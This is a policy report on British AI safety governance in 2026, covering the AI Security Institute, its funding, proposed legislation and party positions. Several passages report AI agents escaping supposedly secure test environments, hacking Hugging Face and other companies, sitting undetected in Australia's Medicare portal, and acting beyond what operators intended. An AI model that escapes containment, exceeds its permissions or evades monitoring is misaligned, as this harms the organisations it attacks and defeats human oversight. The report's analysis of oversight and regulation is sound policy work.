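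By September Burnham had to answer questions about AI in the Commons. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the Financial Times had reported that the company was withholding its latest model from the institute. Burnham replied that AI posed "risks to our national security" but could also help reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. He said Narayan's place at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. Only people who attend those discussions can judge that claim, and he did not name a decision it had changed.

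Narayan (2026) set out a fuller position on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said that Burnham had made AI a central focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and that the institute would help shape international technical standards. He promised an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon. On legislation, he said only that ministers would use it "wherever necessary".

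He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports his view that the government needs expert institutions as well as laws, but it also exposes a weakness in his policy, because the institute, unlike the inspectors, has no Acts to enforce.

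Money followed later that month. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists ten items with a total price, which add up to £621 million. Four of them, worth £415 million, come under the heading of AI security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
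- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences.

Two-thirds of the money went to security, a marked change from Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan. However, most of the security money pays for using AI to defend the country. Only the institute's £120 million, about 19% of the total, clearly pays for testing whether AI systems are dangerous. The biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so ministers will depend on a large gift from two companies whose products the institute is supposed to examine impartially.

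### The institute's letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. Because the letter is public, a future government of another party will be able to read it, although it normally could not see officials' advice to its predecessors.

The directors wrote about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains that AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people still set research priorities. If AI could run the whole process without human intervention, the result would be recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns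 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The business news site Inc. Russia gives a detailed account of their evidence, much of which came from the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher oversaw AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company had reported fully autonomous development of a new model.

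Their argument does not depend on full automation. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Errors those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn what the models can do only after a long delay. The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

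Burnham read their conclusion to MPs. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The letter's claims differ greatly in strength. This conclusion is a forecast, while the figures on automation describe the present. Those figures come largely from the companies' own measurements, however, and six days of work by AI agents may produce much less than six days of work by a good researcher.

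The judgement about safety techniques is the best supported, because the institute has tested models' safeguards since 2023. It also matters most for policy, because a government can conclude that it lacks reliable ways to control self-improving AI without knowing when such AI will arrive.

### Burnham's evidence of 30 November

On the day Downing Street published the letter, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the Commons committee that questions prime ministers. He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. Cabinet committees bring together the relevant ministers to settle questions that cross departments. This one has to address both AI's opportunities and its risks, so its creation does not show which will take priority when they conflict.

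He also described the agreement he wants from the G20, the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth guardrail covers public benefit and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors".

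The first three would extend what the institute already does, or would like companies to do. But Burnham has so far proposed them as principles for negotiation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the leaders' summit to 27–28 November 2027, a year after his evidence, and he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute was to publish details of proposed standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami, and Inc. Russia reports that the institute's draft industry standards would be voluntary. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would stretch its staff further unless ministers funded more posts.

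Burnham quoted the directors' uncertainty to the committee, but Downing Street's press release about his evidence left out the words "highly uncertain" while repeating his warning of a "dangerous tipping point". A reader who saw only the release would think the institute was more confident than it was.

There was a similar problem with the cyberattack on the DWP. The department detected the attack on the night of 26 November and took some online services down (The Korea Times, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*). Pensions and benefits continued to reach claimants. Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" their use (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Other government statements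 that day said only that the evidence "suggested" it. Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

Misuse of AI tools by attackers is also a different danger from AI that escapes human control, and Britain can reduce it with better cyber defences. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, said that recent AI-assisted attacks had exploited known weaknesses and that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attack on DWP therefore supports Burnham's case for stronger defences but provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement, although he used both to argue for the same agreement.

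### Whether the reorganisation or events raised the priority

Barker cites a view from the website UnHerd that the DWP attack and the institute's letter changed Burnham's mind. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Narayan had described AI as a central focus of the G20 presidency more than six weeks before the attack, and the Treasury had announced the institute's £120 million about a month before it. The attack more plausibly explains the reviews of government cyber defences that Burnham ordered and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that will commit ministers to consider whether its rules should cover government services.

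Earlier events are better candidates. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. The researchers' warnings followed in September, and AI-assisted cyberattacks then rose sharply. Burnham said there were more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined.

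Other politicians were responding to the same events. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the subject in September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, was already calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. The institute had supplied much of the evidence that Burnham later used. Pressure came from other parties, from within Labour and from the institute's researchers, so a prime minister who had kept DSIT would probably have moved in the same direction.

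The case for the reorganisation is that it gave Burnham a minister in Cabinet and an institute inside his own part of government before the pressure began. This may have shortened the time between a finding and a decision. In November the institute's directors wrote to him directly, and their letter was public the next day. But Burnham could have let Narayan attend Cabinet without abolishing a department, and Leung had already given the institute a direct link to Downing Street. Rishi Sunak had also made AI safety a personal cause in 2023, while the researchers worked in DSIT.

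Events therefore explain the rise in priority better than the reorganisation does. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July, which suggests he had not planned it. The reorganisation may prove more useful once the incidents fade from the news. If the Cabinet committee is still meeting and taking decisions after several quiet months, the new structure will have kept the issue a priority.

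### What ministers had done by December

Most of the commitments that Burnham's government made between July and November were still promises at the start of December 2026.

| Commitment | Announced | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| Move the institute to the Cabinet Office | 22 July | Done, and the Cabinet Office now speaks for it |
| Let the AI minister attend Cabinet | July | Done |
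| Create an AI Taskforce | 22 July | Has a security adviser |
| Give the institute a further £120 million | October | Promised; later accounts will show what it spends |
| Propose international technical standards | 12 October | Details due before the G20 meeting in Miami |
| Create an AI Cabinet Committee | 30 November | Announced |
| Review government cyber defences | 30 November | Ordered |
| Agree a Manchester Compact | 30 November | A proposal for the G20 summit in November 2027 |

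The completed items are those a prime minister can carry out alone and almost immediately. The unfinished ones need money, other governments or ministers' continuing attention, so it is too early to count them as failures. The government also planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

10 Downing Street put the new money in the Budget at £500 million, to cover tests of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the security of local services such as schools. That figure differs from the Treasury's £621 million, which includes £415 million for security. The three figures cover overlapping work, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

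The institute was still testing models. On 1 December it published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test so far, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive research. Two OpenAI models had solved it. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The simulated company had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

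These results show that the institute continued its technical work and kept its access to at least one major developer after the move. They do not yet show what it will choose to study under Burnham. Its staff had spent five months designing and building the test, so they must have started by the beginning of July, while Starmer was still prime minister and DSIT still existed.

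## Protecting the institute by law and by budget

Ministers kept the AI Security Institute open after both changes of government, but nothing required them to. A law giving the institute a different legal form could make it harder to close, and a law binding AI developers could secure its access to their models. Neither law would fund its researchers, so its budget needs separate protection. By December 2026 ministers had promised the institute more money but had not introduced either law.

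### Four legal forms

| Legal form | Who can close or move it | Procedure | Who can narrow its work | How ministers can weaken it without closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department (the institute now) | Prime minister or departmental minister | A decision, usually followed by a statement to Parliament | Minister, by instruction | Move its staff or money to other work |
| Executive agency | Same | An announcement and an administrative reorganisation | Minister, by rewriting its framework document | Replace the chief executive, change the targets or cut the budget |
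| Arm's-length body without its own Act | Minister, usually by ending its grant | Winding up a company or giving up a charter | Its board, often under the conditions of the grant | Appoint a different board or attach new conditions to the grant |
| Body with duties set by statute | Parliament, or ministers if an Act lets them | A new Act, or an order that Parliament approves | Parliament | Cut the grant, leave posts empty, issue restrictive guidance or ignore its advice |

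The institute's present form is the quickest to set up but gives it the least protection. Peter Kyle needed only a press release to change its remit, and Burnham could move it within days of taking office. But this form also allowed Rishi Sunak's ministers to open the institute within months, and the institute can take up a new subject without waiting for Parliament.

An executive agency, unlike the institute, has separate annual accounts and a published framework document that describes its job. If the institute became one, outsiders could more easily notice a change in its remit or budget, but ministers could still make the change. In August 2020, during the pandemic, Boris Johnson's government announced that it would close Public Health England, an executive agency with thousands of staff, and it did not need an Act of Parliament to do so.

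An arm's-length body usually has a separate legal identity and its own board. Many are set up by their own Acts, but ministers can also create one as a company or by royal charter. The staff answer to the board, so a minister cannot redirect a research team directly. But the minister normally appoints the board and pays the grant, and a body with no other income will not last long without that grant.

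Only a statute forces the government to seek Parliament's agreement before closing a body. A statute also lets outsiders ask a court to intervene if the body stops carrying out a legal duty. But ministers can get around a statute, as the history of Britain's economic forecaster shows.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) as a temporary team within a week of taking office in May 2010. Its job was to produce the official economic forecasts, so that chancellors could no longer adjust them to suit their plans. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* established the OBR in law ten months later.

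Under the Act, the OBR must report on whether the public finances are sustainable, with complete discretion over how. It has a right to the government information it needs. The chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. Three years after it opened, the institute has none of these protections.

In September 2022, less than three weeks after Liz Truss became prime minister, her chancellor announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The 2011 Act required at least two forecasts a year, but not one for every major announcement. The government could therefore bypass the OBR without closing it, cutting its budget or replacing its chair. Truss had taken over from a leader of her own party, which had created the OBR, so this might have seemed the kind of change least likely to threaten it.

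After the 2024 election, Labour closed the gap with the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, which lets the OBR publish an assessment of major tax or spending measures if the government has not asked for one. The OBR therefore had more power after the change of governing party than before it.

Drafters of an Act for the AI Security Institute would need to plan for the same problem. A duty to test frontier models would achieve little if ministers could announce an agreement with a developer without asking what the tests had found. Requiring ministers to respond publicly to serious findings might protect the institute's influence better than listing its tasks in detail.

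An Act could protect the AI Security Institute's staff and purpose much as the 2011 Act protected the OBR's, but securing access to models would be harder. Parliament could easily give the OBR access to information because the government already held it, whereas the institute needs access to models that belong to private companies, most of them American.

### How governments abolish statutory bodies

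Many of the public bodies that the coalition government set out to abolish or merge in 2010 had their own Acts, and repealing those Acts one at a time would have taken years. The *Public Bodies Act 2011* instead let ministers abolish, merge or change the bodies named in its schedules by order. Ministers had to consult first, explain their reasons to Parliament and get both Houses' approval. A Labour government had created England's regional development agencies by statute to promote growth, and the Act itself abolished those outside London.

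Ministers planned to abolish the Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice in England and Wales, but gave up in November 2011 after opposition in the House of Lords. If the board had been a unit inside a department, peers would have had no vote on abolishing it.

Ministers' powers to abolish named bodies by order lapsed after five years, so closing a statutory institute today would normally require a new Act. Parliament can also write a closing procedure into a body's own law. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ministers dissolve that agency, which funds high-risk research, but not until ten years after the Act passed. A similar clause would suit the AI Security Institute, because it would normally protect the institute through two general elections and still let ministers close it later if Britain no longer needed it.

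### The AI bill after July 2024

Labour originally planned a single bill that would bind the leading AI developers and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. The Guardian reported the following February that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that the bill could also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

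Adding copyright gave more people a reason to oppose the bill. Copyright had dominated the final exchanges between the Commons and the Lords over a separate data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A short bill on the institute alone would have avoided that dispute, but ministers did not introduce one.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied in a written answer on the AI Security Institute that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan repeated this principle in April 2026, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principle makes sense for an AI system that a bank or hospital has bought, but it is a poor answer to a question about the institute, which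 tests general-purpose models before anyone has bought them.

City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that the government had not published even a consultation when Liz Kendall was about to replace Kyle in September 2025. The article also cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator and three-quarters wanted the institute to have statutory powers. These figures probably overstate how much people care, because people tend to approve of safety checks when a survey does not mention the cost. But they suggest that public opposition was not why ministers were delaying.

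By January 2026 ministers were defending the voluntary system on its merits. One told Parliament that close collaboration with AI companies had let the institute test more than 30 models, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The second King's Speech since the election opened a new session of Parliament that spring. Ministers carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the old session but still introduced no AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

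Burnham inherited the manifesto promise in July but has not yet had a King's Speech of his own. In August Narayan told Reuters that ministers could legislate if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The manifesto contained no such condition. Narayan also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

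That access proved less secure than he had implied. In October he announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies' goodwill had not been enough, because their own government could overrule them. Narayan could reasonably have treated this as the failure that would justify legislation, but he still did not promise a bill. Breese (2026) reported that month, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

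### The amendments to the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to AI safety legislation now before Parliament. According to 10 Downing Street, it would tighten the rules for essential services such as energy, health and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

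In May 2026, an MP asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with AI-related weaknesses. A minister replied that they would keep the matter under review, as Westminster Brief records. In October, after the summer's escapes by AI agents, Narayan said the government would amend the bill. He wanted organisations to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and he wanted a way to review serious AI incidents.

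Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also pointed out that the duty to report might apply only to the victims of an incident. This would be a serious weakness, because a hospital knows that someone has entered its network, but the developer is more likely to know that its model escaped a test and attacked the hospital. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting would work only if companies monitored their agents closely enough to notice incidents. An OpenAI agent had been in Australia's Medicare portal for months before anyone detected and disclosed it.

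When Burnham described the bill on 30 November, the only amendment in Downing Street's press release was a commitment to review whether government services should be covered. Ministers may still table the others, but amendments have to be relevant to the bill's subject. Rules on reporting cyber incidents fit easily, but that requirement probably excludes a general duty to let the institute test models for their ability to help make biological weapons.

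### What the two committees recommended

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee of MPs and peers held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain redress when AI harms them. It found that current law puts too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI systems and too little on the companies that design them.

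The new body would oversee AI across the economy, issue codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also wanted a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute. But much of its report concerns discrimination, which Kyle excluded from the institute's work in 2025. Ministers could therefore accept many of the committee's recommendations without strengthening the testing of frontier models.

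Narayan had kept the AI brief under Burnham, which encouraged the committee to think that its evidence was still relevant. But the government did not accept the committee's main recommendations. Its reply came after the 14 November deadline. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government promised only to keep the law under review and did not commit to a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory institute.

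The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, bears more directly on frontier AI. The committee's MPs found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or levels of risk;
- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- too little control over how developers train, contain and use models internally;
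- no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to stop an unsafe model;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- unclear liability and routes to redress;
- weak protection for whistleblowers.

The institute has no statute of its own. A House of Commons select committee wanted Parliament to protect the institute's access to models and its ability to recruit, but to give enforcement powers to a new regulator. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would enforce the rules and could pause dangerous training, delay or ban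 a release, and suspend a service.

That would be a large change for a government that, Mondaq reported in September, had just rejected a "kill switch" for turning off a model in an emergency. But Burnham moved closer to the committee's view on 30 November, when he suggested that the independent experts he wanted to check developers might work inside AI companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), told him that his principles echoed many of the committee's own.

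Burnham offered them as the basis for an international agreement, but the committee had said that seeking one must not delay safeguards at home. The government has until January 2027 to reply to the committee under the usual two-month rule. The next King's Speech will be a better test, because it will show whether ministers are willing to give an AI bill parliamentary time.

### Whether the institute should have its own Act

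A statute would make it harder for a new government to quietly close the institute or narrow its work. If the institute's 2023 list of risks had been in an Act, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to remove bias from the list. He might well have won the vote, but he would have had to explain why the subject no longer belonged there. An Act could also guarantee the institute's right to publish findings that embarrass ministers or developers.

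One objection to moving the institute to an arm's-length body is that the move might slow its dealings with ministers and the security agencies. The institute benefits from being close to ministers, as its directors' letter to Burnham showed, and its work on weapons and cyberattacks depends on trust between its researchers and the agencies. If the move happened soon, it would also be the institute's second reorganisation in a short time.

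This is a good argument against making the institute an arm's-length body, but a weak one against giving it a statute. Parliament put GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on a statutory footing in 1994, and it still works under the foreign secretary. An Act could likewise protect the AI Security Institute's purpose and right to publish while keeping it in the Cabinet Office. Kyle's plan combined the two changes, which may have made the legal protection look more disruptive than it needed to be.

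Another objection is that the law would quickly go out of date. Nobody writing an Act in 2023 would have known which tests the institute would need in 2026. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that developers keep updating their systems after release, so a rule that treats each model as a finished product would soon cause problems.

An Act can deal with this by setting a broad purpose and leaving the details to the institute's published plans. The OBR's main duty fits in one sentence and has lasted since 2011. But a broad purpose gives less protection. If an Act said only that the institute must study serious risks from AI, a minister could still drop loss of control from the institute's programme. Parliament could reduce that danger by naming a few lasting areas, such as misuse and loss of human control, and requiring ministers to lay any change before both Houses.

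### Whether to create a separate regulator

Giving the institute powers over developers would raise a harder problem. A company might show the institute an early model, with its weaknesses, because the institute cannot punish the company. If the same researchers could delay the model's release, the company's lawyers would want to decide what the researchers saw. Giving those powers to a separate regulator would let the institute keep a more cooperative relationship with developers, though they would still know that its findings might reach the regulator. Parliament would need to say which findings the institute must pass on. These should clearly include an immediate danger to the public, but perhaps not a weakness that the company fixes before release.

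The fear that regulation would end cooperation has become somewhat less convincing. OpenAI now supports mandatory safety requirements for the leading AI companies, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article notes that expensive rules may suit a rich company better than its smaller competitors. Supporting regulation in principle does not commit OpenAI to accepting a British regulator's decision to stop a release.

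The strongest limit on any British law is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledged. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch later there, and the law would not cover the models it uses internally abroad. People could also still download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. If the US government again forbade American companies to share models, the condition would force Britain to choose between accepting an untested model and going without it.

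Regulation could still improve on the present system for models sold in Britain, because developers now face no penalty for refusing a test. But a regulator would need staff who understood the tests, and it might have to recruit them from the institute. Existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for AI, similarly warned MPs in February 2026 that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ludlam and colleagues also doubt that a single regulator could know enough about sectors as different as healthcare and legal services. That argument is stronger against the human rights committee's economy-wide regulator than against a regulator for frontier AI, which would have a narrower job.

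The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses a compromise in which ministers would hold interim powers and a regulator would follow in a later bill. This would be faster but worse for continuity, because the powers would belong to whichever minister held office, and a new minister might never use them.

There is a good case for giving the institute a legal basis separately from creating a regulator. A short Act for the institute would be fairly cheap and could pass before the government decides how to regulate developers. A regulator would matter more if voluntary testing fails again, but it will take longer to design and needs its own experts. Since 2024 ministers have tied the institute's legal status to a much larger bill, so each delay to that bill has also delayed the simpler reform.

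### What ministers have promised to spend

Official announcements since 2023 do not add up to a year-by-year record of the institute's budget.

| Date | Official promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million to start the Frontier AI Taskforce | Safety research, public-sector uses of AI and wider British AI capabilities |
| November 2023 | The 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute still needs it | The institute's work, with no sum stated |
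| June 2025 | £200 million in the spending review | Downing Street's later figure, which it gave alongside money for AI testing and cyber defence together |
| July 2025 | £15 million for alignment research | A fund for research projects |
| October 2026 | £120 million in the Budget | The institute |

The sums cover different work and different periods, and the £200 million may include programmes outside the institute. An Associated Press report is a better guide to the institute's annual budget. It puts the American counterpart's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth as much, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the institute, or £60 million at about $1.33 to the pound.

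Inflation affects the 2023 promise most. Suppose the institute's budget was £60 million in 2024–25 and prices rise by 3% a year. If ministers keep the budget at £60 million, it will buy about 14% less by 2029–30 (1 − 1 ÷ 1.03⁵). Raising it in line with inflation in each of those five years would cost an extra £28 million or so in total.

The £120 million promised in October 2026 would easily cover that if it comes on top of the existing budget. AFP called it "further" money, which suggests that it does. If it instead replaced the existing budget for three years, the institute would receive £40 million a year, a third less than the estimate based on the Associated Press report. An MP could find out by asking ministers how much the institute will receive each year and how much of that they had promised before the Budget.

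### The 2027 spending review

In June 2025 the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and most investment budgets up to 2029–30. It planned another review for 2027, which would reopen day-to-day budgets for 2028–29 and add two more years. If Burnham's government keeps to that timetable, it will decide in the 2027 review whether the £120 million becomes part of the institute's permanent budget. Temporary money is hard to spend well on a research team, because people with offers from AI companies are unlikely to take a post that may disappear in two years.

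The Cabinet Office, rather than DSIT, will also be bidding for the institute's funding. DSIT's research budget was large enough that small savings elsewhere could have protected a team costing £60 million. The Cabinet Office spends much less and has fewer places to find savings. But its ministers work for the prime minister, and Burnham has made AI central to his G20 presidency. That advantage will be weaker if the Treasury decides after the Manchester summit in November 2027, or if Burnham has turned his attention to another subject by then.

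New duties, such as developing international standards or advising a future regulator, could reduce the money available for testing even if the total budget rises. The institute's managers should therefore estimate the cost of each new task separately before the review. If the Treasury rejects the full amount, ministers will have to choose which work to stop, instead of leaving the institute to cut a little from everything.

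An election must take place by August 2029, so the review's 2027 decisions would also set the budgets for the new government's first two financial years. A new chancellor could change those budgets, but a published annual figure for the institute would make a cut visible.

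## What agreement between the parties is worth

A statute or a published budget slows a new government that wants to change policy, but it lasts only as long as enough politicians want to keep it. Agreement between the parties could therefore protect AI safety policy better than either. A cross-party commitment is a position that the governing party and at least one main opposition party have both stated publicly. British parties could commit to any of three positions: that advanced AI poses serious risks, that the AI Security Institute should exist, and that developers should have legal duties.

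### Why agreement on the risk goes only so far

Politicians can easily say that the risk is serious, but keeping the institute takes skilled staff and roughly £60 million a year, according to the estimate derived from the Associated Press. Legal duties take up parliamentary time, impose costs on companies and could start a dispute with Washington. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that America "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.

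People can believe AI is risky without supporting regulation. Research that NatCen (2025) reviewed for its British Social Attitudes survey found that American conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose regulatory oversight. Political ideology also seemed to shape support for regulation more than self-interest did. British politicians may differ, but the American pattern is a reason not to treat a speech about AI's dangers as a promise to legislate.

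Labour ministers have already shown that a government can acknowledge AI risks without accepting a power to deal with them. On 7 September, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" over the summer. That same week, the government rejected a proposed power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

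The term "legal duties" also covers very different proposals, such as a duty to report incidents, a duty to submit models for testing and a ban on building certain systems. Each would divide the parties differently, so two parties that both promise "regulation" may not agree on any particular rule.

### The parties in 2024

Labour promised binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models. The Conservatives put innovation first and preferred light-touch regulation, according to Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. But they also claimed to lead the world on AI safety, according to The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*. They planned to spend more than £1.5 billion on computing clusters and on research into AI's safe and responsible use, Mishcon de Reya noted.

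According to Autonomy's *Manifesto Review*, the Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework for all sectors, and citizens' assemblies to help guide the use of AI. Civil Service College grouped them with Labour and the Greens as parties that wanted careful regulation, especially of frontier AI, but that description fits Labour best. A framework for all sectors would deal mostly with banks, hospitals and public services that use AI, and might say little about how developers train the most capable models.

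Civil Service College found that Reform UK's manifesto did not mention AI. Comparisons of the parties' positions on AI often omitted the SNP. CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), for instance, covered five other parties.

### The parties in late 2026

Labour has become more worried about the risk but no clearer about the law. Hughes reported that officials have threatened developers with legislation if they are not open about new models. But at Labour's conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS,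 thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a prohibition.

The Conservatives founded the institute, and their front bench still accepts that AI can be dangerous. Ben Spencer, a technology spokesman, has told MPs that Britain must "safeguard against the most serious emerging risks", in a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament that also urged faster development of the British AI industry. On legal duties, individual Conservatives disagree widely:

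- Lord Harper, a former minister, told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply shared principles and that he did not want a single AI regulator, Parallel Parliament records.
- Lord Holmes has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority.
- Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.
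- Lord Fairfax asked ministers in January 2026 to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international ban, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026).

A future Conservative government could quote any of these four to support its policy. Harper's view is the best guide to what such a government would do, because it is closest to what the party did in office.

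The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, has pressed Burnham over a report that Anthropic withheld a model from the institute. Lord Clement-Jones, also a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create the emergency shutdown power, which the government rejected.

In the table, "unclear" means that the evidence does not settle a party's position. The party may still have one.

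| Party | The risk is serious | The institute should exist | Developers should have legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Yes | Yes, with more money | Promised in 2024, with no bill by December 2026 |
| Conservatives | Yes | Founded it | Declined in government; members now disagree |
| Liberal Democrats | Yes | Leader has defended its access to models | Yes, though mostly for AI in general |
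| Greens | Yes in 2024; unclear in 2026 | Unclear | Yes in 2024; unclear in 2026 |
| Reform UK | Manifesto silent in 2024; unclear in 2026 | Unclear | Manifesto silent in 2024; unclear in 2026 |
| SNP | Some members say so; party position unclear | Unclear | Some members back a ban on superintelligence |

Plaid Cymru is a small party, but it has a clear position. Cambrian News' *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) reported that Plaid MP Ben Lake has called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and described his party as "at the forefront" of the subject.

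The parties agree most strongly about the risk. They have shown their agreement on the institute mainly through their actions in government, as the Conservatives opened it and Labour kept it through two prime ministers. There has arguably been a cross-party commitment to legal duties since 2024, when Labour and the Liberal Democrats both promised new rules in their manifestos, but it has produced no law on frontier AI. A lack of votes did not prevent one, because the two parties together had far more than enough MPs to pass a bill.

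Reform's position is the most important gap. *UK Compass*, an undated polling report, put the party above a third of the vote in seats with majorities under 3%. The next general election could therefore give real power to a party that has never said in a manifesto what it would do with the institute.

### Sobel's bill and the September letter

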